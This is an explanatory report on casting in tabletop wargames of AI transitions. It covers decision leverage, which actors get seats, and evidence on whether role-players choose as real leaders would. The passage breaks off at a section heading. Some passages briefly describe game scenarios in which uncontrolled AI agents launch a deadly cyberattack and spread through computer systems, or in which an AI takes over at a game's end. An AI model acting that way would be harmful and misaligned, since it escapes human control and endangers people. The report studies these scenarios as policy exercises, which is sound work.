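# Player casting in tabletop wargames of AI transitions

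## What these games are and what decision leverage means

Tabletop wargames of AI transitions are role-playing exercises about the years in which companies and governments build very capable AI. Players meet in person or on a call, and each plays an actor who can influence events, such as a president, a company chief, a regulator or sometimes the AI itself. They negotiate and make decisions in turns while the technology advances. AI researchers have run such games since at least 2017, and by 2026 senior officials in several countries had played them. "Player casting" covers which actors are included in the game, who plays them, and how the organisers tell them to play.

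*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game held in Cambridge before 2020, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed to the New York Times that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at any intellectual task) existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The person running the game determined how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so we cannot tell from the ending alone whether the three presidents could have changed the outcome, or whether AGI would have arrived whatever they did.

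### The parts of a game

The Cambridge game had three seats. A seat is a role in which a player or team acts for one person or organisation. These early games typically lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiate and then choose public actions, which everyone hears about, and private actions, such as espionage or a secret research programme, which they keep from their rivals. Rivals can respond only to the actions they know about.

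The facilitator runs the game, describes the world and usually adjudicates, which means deciding what follows from the players' actions by rules, dice, judgement or a mix. In the early games that Avin and colleagues ran, facilitators mostly used judgement and occasionally a random number generator. Umpires did much the same job in older war games. *Definitions*, the Naval Postgraduate School's glossary of wargaming terms, describes "free Kriegsspiel", a style of war game from after 1870 in which an umpire hears two opposing plans and decides which will prevail, drawing on precedent, experience and his own judgement.

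In the debrief after the last turn, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and the players assess how well they served their roles' goals and say which rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues rely on this stage to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. It is a modest safeguard, because players can object only to rulings they noticed, and some of them know less about AI than the facilitator.

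*An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985) lists seven elements of a wargame: objectives, scenario, data, models, rules (with the umpires who apply them), players, and analysis. Designers and sponsors settle the first five before play begins.

### What Perla's definition guarantees

Peter Perla, an analyst at the US Center for Naval Analyses, gave a standard definition in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990). A wargame is a model or simulation of warfare that involves no real troops, and in which the course of events "affects and is in turn affected by the decisions" of players on the opposing sides. By 2007 he had loosened the definition to allow any number of players, which better suits a contest among several companies and governments. American military doctrine, in the version that Appleget, Kline and Burks quote, similarly emphasizes people who "make decisions and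 respond to the consequences of those decisions".

In any game that fits Perla's definition, some human choice changes events, and the designer guarantees this before play begins. A finding that "the players' decisions shaped the transition" is therefore no evidence about real transitions. Play can still show which choices mattered, and how, under the game's rules.

The guarantee also covers only the sequence of events, not the ending. In a proper wargame, players could start wars, sign treaties and bankrupt one another, and an uncontrolled AI could still take over at the end of every run. A game can therefore produce the result that no player could prevent something, provided the designers left that possibility open.

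Perla and Barrett advised that wargaming is less relevant where physical or technical parameters matter more than human decisions. Avin and colleagues adopt a similar condition from the policy scholar Edward Parson, for whom role-play suits problems whose key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents. This advice is sensible, but it also creates a selection effect, because people who wargame an AI transition have already taken the disputed view that it depends more on what leaders decide than on how hard the engineering is.

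### Adjudicated games and scripted exercises

Many events called "tabletop exercises" do not meet Perla's condition. A US government guide, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a session in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks participants about their roles, responsibilities and decisions. Their answers need not change what happens next. The useful distinction is between adjudicated games, in which players' actions change later events, and scripted exercises, in which later events are written in advance and happen whatever the players decide. This report uses "tabletop wargame" for both, which is broader than Perla's usage.

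*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of scripting. The researchers, at the American research organisation RAND, ran one exercise four times with different people playing the US president's senior national security advisers. Each group went through what the paper calls a "predeveloped scenario over two turns". In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players argue about the culprit and recommend a response. In the second, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The responses players wanted in the first turn varied greatly depending on whom they blamed, but every group then faced essentially the same second turn.

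An exercise built this way cannot show what the advisers could have changed, such as whether an early shutdown order would have stopped the agents. Smith and colleagues instead had notetakers record which questions the players needed answered, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished somebody had already written.

*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) separates the "presented narrative", which the designers write, from the "constructed narrative", which the players make by acting and talking. Most games contain both. An event belongs to the constructed narrative if it would not have happened had the players chosen otherwise.

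The part of a game that designers present can outweigh the part that players create. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise from June 2001 with the former senator Sam Nunn as president, the designers assumed that each case would infect ten more people. Perla and McGrady think this was wrong and made the epidemic virtually unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress that the players had been "desperate". They may well have been, but mainly because of the transmission rate the designers had assumed.

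### Teaching, exploring and testing

Organisers run these games to teach the players, to explore possible futures or to test plans. A design that serves one purpose can undermine another.

CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page on the best-known AI game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, puts teaching first. Its listed aims include making radically transformative AI feel more plausible to policy teams and students, and passing on key lessons from AI governance research. The designers of a game like this choose its lessons before anyone plays. If players come away convinced that racing is dangerous, the teaching worked, but their conviction isn't evidence that racing is dangerous.

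Exploratory games need to give players more freedom. Avin and colleagues let players choose their own roles and try anything, and found that these unstructured games produced many different scenarios but made patterns hard to identify. The researchers also compressed the calendar so that dramatic change arrived within a few political terms, partly because this made for "a more engaging and dramatic setting", and they stress this bias at every debrief. The compressed calendar is a reasonable way to get players thinking about upheaval, but a poor basis for estimating how long a real government would have to act.

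A wargame can test a plan only if one exists. Perla and Barrett describe naval commanders who "pre-play" their war plans and run into difficulties that nobody had foreseen. AI games usually have less of a plan to test. In the Los Angeles exercise, players said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities that a response plan would need. In practice, a game meant to test AI crisis plans tends to produce a list of what such a plan should contain, which is useful but doesn't show whether the plan would work.

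### Where the games came from

Military wargames go back to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, but political ones are much younger. In the mid-1950s Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and other social scientists at RAND ran games in which specialists acted for governments, referees ruled on whether moves were plausible, and a separate group played "nature", meaning events that no government controls. Tables of firepower were little help in judging diplomatic moves, so much of the adjudication relied on judgement, and games about AI inherited that arrangement.

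In 2017 Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, joined a three-person role-play about AI futures at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He began developing his own version, and by early 2020 he and his collaborators had tested it at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. At first it was free-form and relied on an expert facilitator. Later the team wrote down the actors' powers, resources and research options so that less expert facilitators could run it and sessions would vary less. It became Intelligence Rising, which the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen since 2022. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, March 2025) describes a game played with cards and dice over four to five hours, typically by four teams representing governments and technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws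 on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its exercise on its own published scenario, AI 2027. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group has reported more than 30 runs, with players from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staffers and journalists. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is Adler's account of playing the AI. Each round lasted half an hour and represented a few months, and his first task was to roll dice.

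RAND returned to the subject with its "Day After AGI" series, which adapts an older RAND crisis format. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of the series, drawn from nine scenarios, in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Players in this format have less control over events than Goldhamer's specialists had. The sessions last two hours and require no preparation so that busy people will attend, but that length leaves little time for adjudication.

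### Decision leverage

People who run or read about these games often want to know who could have changed the ending. Decision leverage puts a number on that. It is the largest difference in the probability of an outcome between two feasible choices by one actor, with everybody else free to respond:

$$L_i(O)=\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,A_i}\big[\,P(O\mid a)-P(O\mid b)\,\big]$$

Here $i$ is the actor, $O$ is the outcome, and $A_i$ is the set of choices open to the actor. $P(O\mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome if the actor chose $a$ and the others then reacted as they would. Leverage runs from 0, where none of the actor's choices changes the probability of the outcome, to 1, where the actor can alone determine whether it happens. Leverage is specific to an outcome, so a regulator might have a lot of leverage over when a company releases a system and almost none over whether a rival country builds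 one.

A decision's leverage depends largely on how others respond. As an invented example, suppose a company can launch a new system now or delay it, and the outcome is that somebody releases an unsafe system this year. If the company launches, the chance is 40%. If it delays and nobody else reacts, the chance is 10%, so its leverage looks like 30 percentage points. But if a rival reacts to the delay by rushing out a less tested system, the chance rises back to 35%, and the company's leverage is only 5 points. Responses can also increase leverage. If the delay instead gives two governments time to agree on safety tests, and the chance falls to 5%, the leverage is 35 points.

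The leverage of different actors need not add up to 1. Suppose two firms can each build a dangerous system, and each will do so whatever the other does. Neither can prevent the outcome alone, so each has a leverage of zero, although together they could prevent it entirely. If a launch needs two officials' signatures and each would otherwise sign, either official can stop it, so each has a leverage of 1. Leverage also depends on what an actor could do, however unlikely, so a president may have very high leverage through an order that no president would ever give.

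Leverage is harder to estimate from play than to define. A single game follows one branch, so the Cambridge game showed only one possible 2035. Perla and Barrett point out that nobody can refight a wargame and change only the random numbers, because the people will not decide the same way twice. Running many games helps, but comparing them can mislead. Avin and colleagues noticed that players reached safety agreements more easily when they already leaned towards cooperation or saw a common threat. Games with an agreement may therefore end better partly because of the players or circumstances that produced it, so comparing them with other games could overstate the agreement's effect. Any probability estimated from a game also depends on that game's rules. In 1985 Perla and Barrett complained of hearing "We proved that in the wargame" more and more often in defence circles. They considered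 games good for investigating processes and bad for calculating outcomes.

Leverage differs from formal authority, which is being entitled to decide, and from capacity, which is having the means to carry a decision out. A head teacher has the authority to open the school on a snowy morning, but if the buses have stopped and the staff cannot get in, the classrooms stay empty. A plumber has the capacity to mend a tenant's boiler, but if he turns the job down, the landlord rings another plumber and the heating is still back on by evening. Players in an AI game may have authority from the office they represent and capacity from a budget or a staff of researchers, yet still have little leverage. A president with both can ban a dangerous project and find that it has moved abroad by the next turn.

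## Which actors are given a seat

Game designers have to guess, before anyone plays, which actors will matter. Avin and colleagues treat this choice as an open research question because the list of candidates keeps growing. It includes militaries, charities, artists, environmentalists, criminals and ordinary citizens as well as governments and companies. No game has room for all of them. An actor without a seat can still appear in the story, but the facilitator decides how it behaves, so play reveals little about its leverage.

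### From free choice to four teams

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form games in which players mostly chose their own roles. Some played heads of government, diplomats, or military and health officials. Others ran technology, robotics, weapons or healthcare companies, or played academics, campaign groups, think tanks, the EU or the UN. The researchers deliberately varied the mix to see which stories emerged when players held different kinds of power. Religion, new social movements, health and the environment each came up at least once.

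The next version fixed the cast at eight characters in four teams. The Chinese team had the president and the minister of national defence, and the American team had the president and the secretary of defense. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Avin and colleagues designed this cast around seven questions, such as how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built, and how far a state will pay for the harm its own companies cause. Nearly all seven are about what states and large companies do. This is a reasonable way to choose a cast, but the resulting game is unlikely to show that any other kind of actor, such as a trade union, matters.

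CSER now counts five versions of the game for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game. The companies now include Microsoft and Baidu as well as Alphabet, but the two states are still the United States and China.

### Why the designers kept the cast small

The designers keep the cast small mainly because, in the early games, players whose actors neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to govern it had few actions available and rarely changed the outcome. The designers also argue that a small cast matches reality, because a few organisations hold most of the computing power and talent that advanced AI requires.

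Time also limits the number of teams. Going from four teams to thirteen raises the number of possible two-way negotiations from six to 78. In a half-hour round, a facilitator could spend about seven minutes with each of four teams but only about two with each of thirteen, even if the teams spent none of the round negotiating.

The current rules would produce the remark about minor actors whatever the world was like, so the remark isn't evidence about the world. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for Intelligence Rising's players, gives two ways to win. A team can safely develop a "transformative" technology, such as AGI, or hold a three-point lead over everyone else for a full turn in military ("hard") power, soft power, cyber power or budget. Every turn, each team must assign all its AI researchers, which the game calls "talent", to new technologies or products. Successful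 research adds to the team's other powers. In the briefing's examples, a general language model adds a point of talent, a text-completion product adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Teams can also spend their budget on hiring more talent.

Research capacity compounds. If the UN joined this game with no researchers, it would have two ordinary actions a round while its rivals' powers grew. It would almost certainly lose, and we would learn nothing about the real UN from the loss.

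The designers' remark is about the early games, most of which had no talent points or technology tree, so the written rules can't be the whole explanation. The facilitator's judgement might explain it. The facilitator had to decide whether a boycott would move a president, and one who already believed that labs and governments drive events would tend to rule that it didn't. The players' imagination may also have mattered. Most of the actions that Avin and colleagues list, such as launching research programmes, regulating products or breaking up companies, require a company or a state, and lobbying is one of the few that a campaign group could readily attempt.

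The remark is therefore more convincing for some outcomes than for others. The concentration of computing power and talent is independent evidence that outsiders have little leverage over who builds the most advanced AI first. Whether outsiders could delay a system, or force a government to regulate it, depends on how leaders respond to strikes, lawsuits and lost elections. In the early games, either the facilitator chose those responses or other players did, with little time to think about them.

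The concentration argument led the designers to overlook OpenAI, even though it did the kind of advanced research they were looking for. The only companies in the 2020 cast were Alphabet and Tencent, and the designers admit that their games missed start-ups and the rise of OpenAI in particular. Avin and colleagues mention that some players founded new organisations during the game, which is a partial remedy. But those organisations began as existing players' projects, whereas OpenAI began as a rival to Alphabet. A cast based on who holds computing power and talent today will tend to leave out actors who acquire them later.

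### What wider casts add

The AI Futures Project uses a larger cast. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* lists the US president, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company as example roles. The game that Adler played had a dozen people at the table. One played the president's chief of staff, and another played the entire "AI safety ecosystem". The group's games also have seats for Europe, several AI companies and the AI itself. For an online version, the group has proposed that language models play the other characters, which would make it easier to add roles.

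Having one player represent the whole safety community distorts it in two ways. The real community includes company employees, academics and charities, who disagree about whether to work with the labs or campaign to stop them. A single player can't split into factions, so the community looks better coordinated than it is. The player also has only half an hour to do what hundreds of people would do over several months, which probably makes the community look less active than it is.

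The Endgame, designed by D. Scott Phoenix, had about 40 players when he tested it in Berkeley. Teams of three played OpenAI, the US government, investors ("Capital"), "The Public" and "The AI", among others, over three rounds. The Public spent two rounds grumbling and worrying, then appeared to launch a coup against the US government, and the game ended with the conflict unresolved. Three players can agree on a coup much faster than a real population could. The game also had no system for the public's ordinary powers, such as voting in elections, withholding labour or refusing to buy a product. Most of what any team could do depended on the game master's discretion.

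Phoenix originally included the EU as well, but the EU players found little to do. This supports the Intelligence Rising designers less than it seems to, given what the EU did in a game on another subject.

In September 2025 the organisation Sentient Futures brought 19 leaders of the animal movement together in Warsaw for a three-hour game. They played governments, AI companies, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, funders, the media and animal advocates. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-enabled system for farming caged chickens, called Golden Wing, at home and in parts of Africa. The EU blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, and China offered a cage-free version to get into the European market. The EU had leverage in this game because the outcome at stake was how farmers would keep chickens, and China wanted access to European buyers.

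The advocates did much worse. Their mass campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa had little effect on consumers, who cared more about price and availability. The US government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, which stalled its development in the US for the rest of the game. Some advocacy groups later lost their charitable status after meat-industry lobbyists raised concerns about the economy. As the risk of war grew, governments worried about feeding people and put animal welfare aside. A short-lived agreement to pause AI development collapsed, and by the final turn the United States and China were close to war.

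The organisers concluded that great-power moves repeatedly overrode the advocates' efforts. This is fairly weak evidence about real campaigns. The organisers had adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's exercise, in which the great powers are already racing, and AGI arrived after the second of the game's four rounds. Public campaigns often need years to work, so this timing put the advocates at a disadvantage from the start. The organisers said that next time they would force more of the players' actions to be about animals. One participant also thought the animal groups "woefully underprepared", and a poorly prepared team may never find the choice that would have made the most difference.

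In a smaller but more informative episode from the same game, advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked for a while, but once AGI arrived, the company no longer needed those employees, and the US government ordered it to fire them. This gives a specific reason why an actor might lose leverage, which is that workers can bargain only while they are hard to replace. Researchers could check that against real labour disputes without relying on the rest of the game.

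A cast can also be narrow because it leaves out foreign governments. *No Man's Land*, a game from the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, has eight seats, as many as Intelligence Rising's original cast. Five are for chief executives of fictional AI companies, and the other three are for a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official. The fictional president, a television comedian, has promised to replace every federal worker with AI. Players have to weigh productivity against jobs, and open-source against proprietary technology, in far more detail than a game about a race between two countries would allow. They can discuss competition with China, but they have no Chinese player to negotiate with, so the game can't show whether a treaty would have been possible.

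### Governments and companies as a single mind

When one person plays the United States, the country has a single set of goals and acts on them at once. The political scientist Graham Allison criticised this view of government in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to compare three models of how governments act.

In the rational actor model, a government behaves like one person who weighs the options and picks the best. In the organisational model, most of what a government does comes from large organisations following established routines. Allison used this model to explain why Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites in the same layout as at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. In the third model, governmental politics, a decision results from bargaining between officials with different jobs and interests. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba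 followed days of argument among advisers, some of whom wanted air strikes.

Suppose the player who is US president decides to halt all large AI training runs. If that player is the whole government, the halt takes effect as soon as the facilitator accepts it. Under the organisational model, the halt depends on practical matters such as which agency knows where the data centres are and whether it has any inspectors. Under governmental politics, the defence secretary might refuse to stop military projects, which could result in a partial halt that nobody had proposed. A game with one player per country leaves out both obstacles, so it will tend to overstate the president's leverage and the speed at which a government can act.

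Putting several people on a team restores some of the bargaining. Each Intelligence Rising team had two characters, and Avin and colleagues saw alliances form between roles in different organisations, such as the heads of AI labs. That could not have happened if each company had been one player. The chief of staff in Adler's game adds less, because that role works for the president and has no department to defend.

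Exercises for governments often go further by dividing one government among several players. Shamir and colleagues cast the 15 to 20 senior officials in each of their European sessions as members of a Cabinet. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* gave separate roles to US departments and agencies, including the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, in a crisis over Chinese AGI. It also included roles for foreign actors such as China. Participants had to deal with conflicting priorities and blind spots in their own institutions, which a single player representing the US government would not have faced.

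Even a divided cast captures only part of Allison's argument. Someone playing the CIA can argue as the agency might, but cannot act out thousands of employees following a procedure. If the real procedure takes six weeks, the facilitator has to know that and build the delay into the game.

Companies present the same problem. A single player representing OpenAI cannot act out a conflict like the one in November 2023, when the company's board dismissed its chief executive and staff threatened to resign unless he returned.

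### Who usually has no seat

Legislatures, courts, employees, investors, chip makers and voters rarely get seats of their own. Exceptions include the congressional liaison in Lux Capital's game and the investors in The Endgame, but no cast described here includes courts. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors and neglected marginalised ones. That explains why some groups are missing, but not why courts and legislatures are, since neither is marginal.

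Leaving out an actor who can block others inflates the leverage of those who remain. Suppose a president can order a dangerous project to stop. If nobody challenges the order, it has an 80% chance of stopping the project, and without the order the project certainly goes ahead. In a game with no court, the president's leverage is 80 percentage points, but if a real court would strike down the order half the time, the true figure is 40. The players would have no way of noticing the error, because without a court in the game, none of them had a reason to challenge the order.

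Some designers represent the missing actors with a number. Avin and colleagues added a measure called "world chaos", which covers several harmful side effects of AI, including how excitement about AI can distract states from inequality and climate change. In the later player briefing, everyone loses if "global stability" falls to zero. This gives all the teams a reason to care about unrest, which is better than ignoring it. But a shared penalty can't represent voters who remove one government and keep another, or workers who offer to call off a strike in return for a concession.

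AI companies seem to take the public seriously as an actor. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that leading labs were running war games, apparently to prepare for a mass political revolt against their products. This suggests that the labs think the public could do them serious damage.

Chip makers are also easy to leave out, in their case because the role sounds dull. A player running TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, might spend the whole game building factories and hoping that nobody attacks Taiwan. But a role's importance can change during play. In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. A month of Taiwan's chip production then made up a much larger share of the remaining computing power,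 and Taiwan became far more important to everyone. The project's usual cast has no seat for a chip maker, so no player was there to decide who would get the next shipment.

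## Whether players choose as real leaders would

Once an actor has a seat in the game, a player decides what that actor does. If the player acting for China reacts to an American pause in a way no Chinese leader would, the game gives a wrong estimate of the American president's leverage, even if the American president is played well.

### What organisers ask players to do

Players can approach a role in several ways. Suppose a player is the chief executive of an AI company whose safety team wants a three-month delay, while a rival is close behind. She might predict what the company's real chief executive would do, which could well be to release the system on time. She might do what she thinks a chief executive ought to do, and delay. Or she might act as she herself would in the job, with her own caution and ambition but under pressure from the company's investors. An observer who sees only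 that she delayed can't tell which approach she took, and if she delayed because she thought it was right, her choice is poor evidence of what the real company would do.

RAND's social scientists ran a series of political games in 1955 and 1956. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of those games, most teams had to follow a "predicted strategy", meaning whatever they judged their government would really do. The American team could try any strategy it thought best, and could ignore the administration's foreign policy and the domestic pressures that limit a real president.

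This asymmetry suited one of the designers' purposes. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists, as one benefit of such games, the chance to test a strategy before it is tried in the real world. Testing an American strategy requires that the American players be free to choose it and that everyone else respond realistically. Estimating American leverage requires the same. But letting the American players ignore domestic politics probably went too far, because it gave them choices that no president has, and leverage includes only feasible choices.

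Avin and colleagues told players to pursue their role's goals within real-world constraints, but not to be overly conservative. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. This makes statistical sense, because a long run of likely choices can itself be unlikely. Suppose the players in a game make 16 decisions between them, and each time the obvious choice is 90% likely. The chance that real leaders would make the obvious choice all 16 times is only about 19%. On average, they would depart from it 1.6 times.

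But the rule works only as well as the player's guesses. Someone who misunderstands the Chinese government will also misjudge which of its actions would be surprising. Players also choose when to use their unlikely action, and many will save it for a dramatic moment. If a surprise near the end of a game matters more than one at the start, this timing will make unusual behaviour look more important than it is.

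Organisers also differ in how they prepare players. In some early games, Avin and colleagues had the facilitator meet each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to develop the role and discuss the strategic questions that interested them. In others, the facilitator listed the roles and left players to do their own reading. Later the team wrote information sheets for each organisation and character. A private meeting probably gives the player a fuller character, but the facilitator, who will later rule on whether that character's actions succeed, may supply much of it. Sheets at least give every group the same starting point.

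Players drift between approaches to their roles, however they are briefed. After one online game of Intelligence Rising, a player on the American team admitted to alternating between modelling how a real administration would act and playing an altruist who had got into government under false pretences. The team had brokered an international agreement to stop most research into more powerful AI, then agreed to ignore Alphabet's violations of it. It is hard to say whether either choice was a prediction of what the United States would do.

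### How well role-play has predicted real decisions

There is some evidence that role-play can predict what people in a conflict will decide. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up a state-owned generator in 1999. Its executives role-played the competitors' managers, but the results conflicted so badly with their beliefs that they ignored them. One of the company's managers later said that the role-play had predicted what happened and that they had suffered for ignoring it.

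Green tested the method on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise:

- artists demanding financial support from a government;
- a proposal by the electronics company Philco to cooperate with another business on distribution;
- a dispute between American football players and team owners over shares of revenue;
- an investment decision at British Steel;
- a drug company's board deciding what to do about Panalba, a drug that had put it in conflict with consumers;
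- a nurses' strike over pay.

Participants chose the most likely decision from a list of possibilities. Twenty-one game theorists, who study strategic behaviour mathematically, made 99 forecasts. Using unaided judgement, 290 people with no special knowledge of the conflicts made 207 forecasts. A third group of 933 people, mostly university students, acted out the conflicts in groups and produced 158 forecasts.

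The role-players first read about their own role, which they stayed in from then on, and then read about the conflict. In the nurses' strike, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They wore name badges and usually negotiated for 45 minutes to an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out, the players recorded what they thought the group would have decided. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

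| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Philco's proposal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| British Steel | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Panalba | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The averages in the last row are right, but they give each conflict equal weight. If every forecast counts equally instead, role-play rises to about 70%, game theorists stay at 37% and unaided judgement falls to 25%. Role-play rises because 83 of its 158 forecasts came from the Panalba case, where it did well. Weighting the conflicts equally, as Green does, is fairer.

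Panalba is also the only case in which the game theorists beat the role-players. Nobody represented the consumers, so the board members had no opponent to negotiate with. J. Scott Armstrong, whose earlier experiments supplied four of the six cases, set this case aside in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002). In the other five, role-players were right 61% of the time and game theorists 28%, which is no better than chance. An AI company's board deciding privately whether to release a risky product may be closer to Panalba than to a pay negotiation. For such a decision, role-play might add little to the assumption that the board will follow its interests.

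Single role-plays were often wrong, but the most common decision across groups matched the real one in five of the six conflicts. In the sixth, the real government gave in to the artists' demands. Only four of the 14 groups reached that decision, although nine more came close. These results are a good reason to run a game several times, provided the groups start from the same situation.

Role-play seems to work in large part because the players interact. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They collected 101 forecasts about nine conflicts from 27 naval postgraduate students, who imagined how the people involved would see the situation but did not act it out. The forecasts were little better than chance, and novices also did badly.

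Parts of AI games depend on the method that failed. When facilitators decide how an absent court or trade union would respond, they are imagining themselves in its place. A player who plans a secret research programme alone is doing much the same. Decisions that players reach by bargaining with each other therefore deserve more trust than decisions one person makes alone.

### Objections to the experiments

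One objection was that Green's choice of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) checked this by keeping five of the original conflicts, dropping Panalba and choosing three new ones, including an escalating international confrontation and a telecommunications takeover battle. Across the eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32%, and role-players 62%. Role-players were still the most accurate, but game theorists no longer did better than students.

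Another objection is that the game theorists were a poor test of game theory. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting decisions in individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Green had written to 558 game theorists, and six of those who declined thought the theory did not suit these problems. Students who rated the participants' answers found little sign that they had applied it, giving an average score of 2.2 out of 10. So we may not learn much about game theory from the experiments, but this doesn't affect role-play's lead over unaided judgement. Green maintained in his reply to commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), that role-play was preferable to both.

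The list of options is a bigger problem for applying these results to AI. Participants chose from decisions the researchers had written in advance, and in the sessions Green ran, role-players knew before they started that their decision would have to match one of these. Everyone had the list, so it can't explain why role-players beat the others. But it probably raised everyone's scores, because a group that would never have thought of a long-term contract with Philco could see one on the questionnaire.

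Green also did not randomly assign people to the three methods. He took many of the results from Armstrong's earlier studies and added new participants. The hundreds of forecasts covered only six conflicts, later eight, which is a small number to generalise from, particularly as most were commercial or labour disputes.

### Why AI games are harder to check

Researchers could score Green's role-players because they knew how the conflicts had ended. Nobody can score a game about an AI transition this way, because no full transition has happened yet. Green's conflicts were also familiar. A student who has never worked in a hospital still knows what a strike is, what nurses want from one and roughly how strikes end. Nobody has comparable experience of a president learning that a company's AI can do most of the company's research.

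Avin and colleagues cite Armstrong's view that role-play suits forecasting when people expect large changes and the decision makers are in conflict. An AI transition meets both conditions, which is a reason to try role-play but not evidence that players choose as real leaders would.

Accuracy is harder to achieve in a longer game. Green's groups had to get one decision right, whereas players in an AI game make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. If players matched real leaders 64% of the time on every decision, and their errors were independent, they would match four decisions in a row about 17% of the time and eight in a row about 3% of the time. These figures probably understate how often a game would reach the right outcome, because different decisions can lead to the same outcome. For example, a president might stop a project by court order or by cutting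 off its electricity. But a game's detailed story is still much less reliable than any single decision in it.

AI games also rarely give players a list of options, so players have to think of their own. Some of the most important options may be things that no government has done before. If a team never considers a joint US-Chinese inspection agency, the game will not show any benefit from having one.

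### How a role changes its holder's judgement

Assigning people a role affects how they interpret evidence. In 1961, Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people identical sets of numbers and asked for forecasts. Those told they were cost analysts gave different forecasts from those told they were sales analysts. Statman and Tyebjee repeated the experiment in 1985 with similar results.

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) found the same effect in a legal dispute. They told half of their participants to act as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's, then gave everyone the same briefing. The two groups gave different answers when asked what a fair judgement would be, and each interpreted the material in ways that favoured its own side. Green's role-players also learned their roles before reading about the conflict, so they may well have been biased in a similar way.

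The bias that roles create may help if the aim is to predict behaviour. Real lawyers and company chiefs presumably have it too, and outsiders who read both sides calmly may expect more compromise than actually happens. But a student who has played a union negotiator for ten minutes may be much less biased than an experienced negotiator, or may exaggerate the part. The experiments show that roles bias people, but not whether an assigned role biases them as much as the real job would.

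The bias from playing a role is a bigger problem when organisers ask players what they have learned. Someone who has spent an afternoon running an AI company is not a neutral judge of whether regulation would have worked. Avin and colleagues cite the experiments as a reason to use larger and more varied groups. That helps when people in different roles compare their views, but it won't remove a bias shared by everyone who played a company. Organisers could also ask for each player's opinions before assigning roles and again after the debrief.

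Players can also become more cautious than their opinions suggest. In RAND's social science games, W. P. Davison noticed that people who had called for bold policies in lectures and articles usually became as careful as the leaders they had criticised. When he ran a later version at MIT, a graduate student who was a staunch Democrat played the United States and admitted in the debrief to feeling sympathy, for the first time, for John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

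RAND's mathematicians had built a rival game in 1954. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries. Players in the social scientists' game never used nuclear weapons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which made players feel how serious their decisions were. The mathematicians' game represented a nuclear attack as a table of percentage losses.

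That explanation is plausible, but the two games differed in almost every other way. The mathematicians' players could see each other's boards and managed 19 countries between them. The social scientists used regional experts and, in the last round, three senior diplomats, who played almost full-time for a month. Any of these differences might have prevented war. The comparison shows that a game's design can greatly affect how willing its players are to start a nuclear war, but not which group behaved more like Eisenhower.

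### Whether students or experts can stand in for leaders

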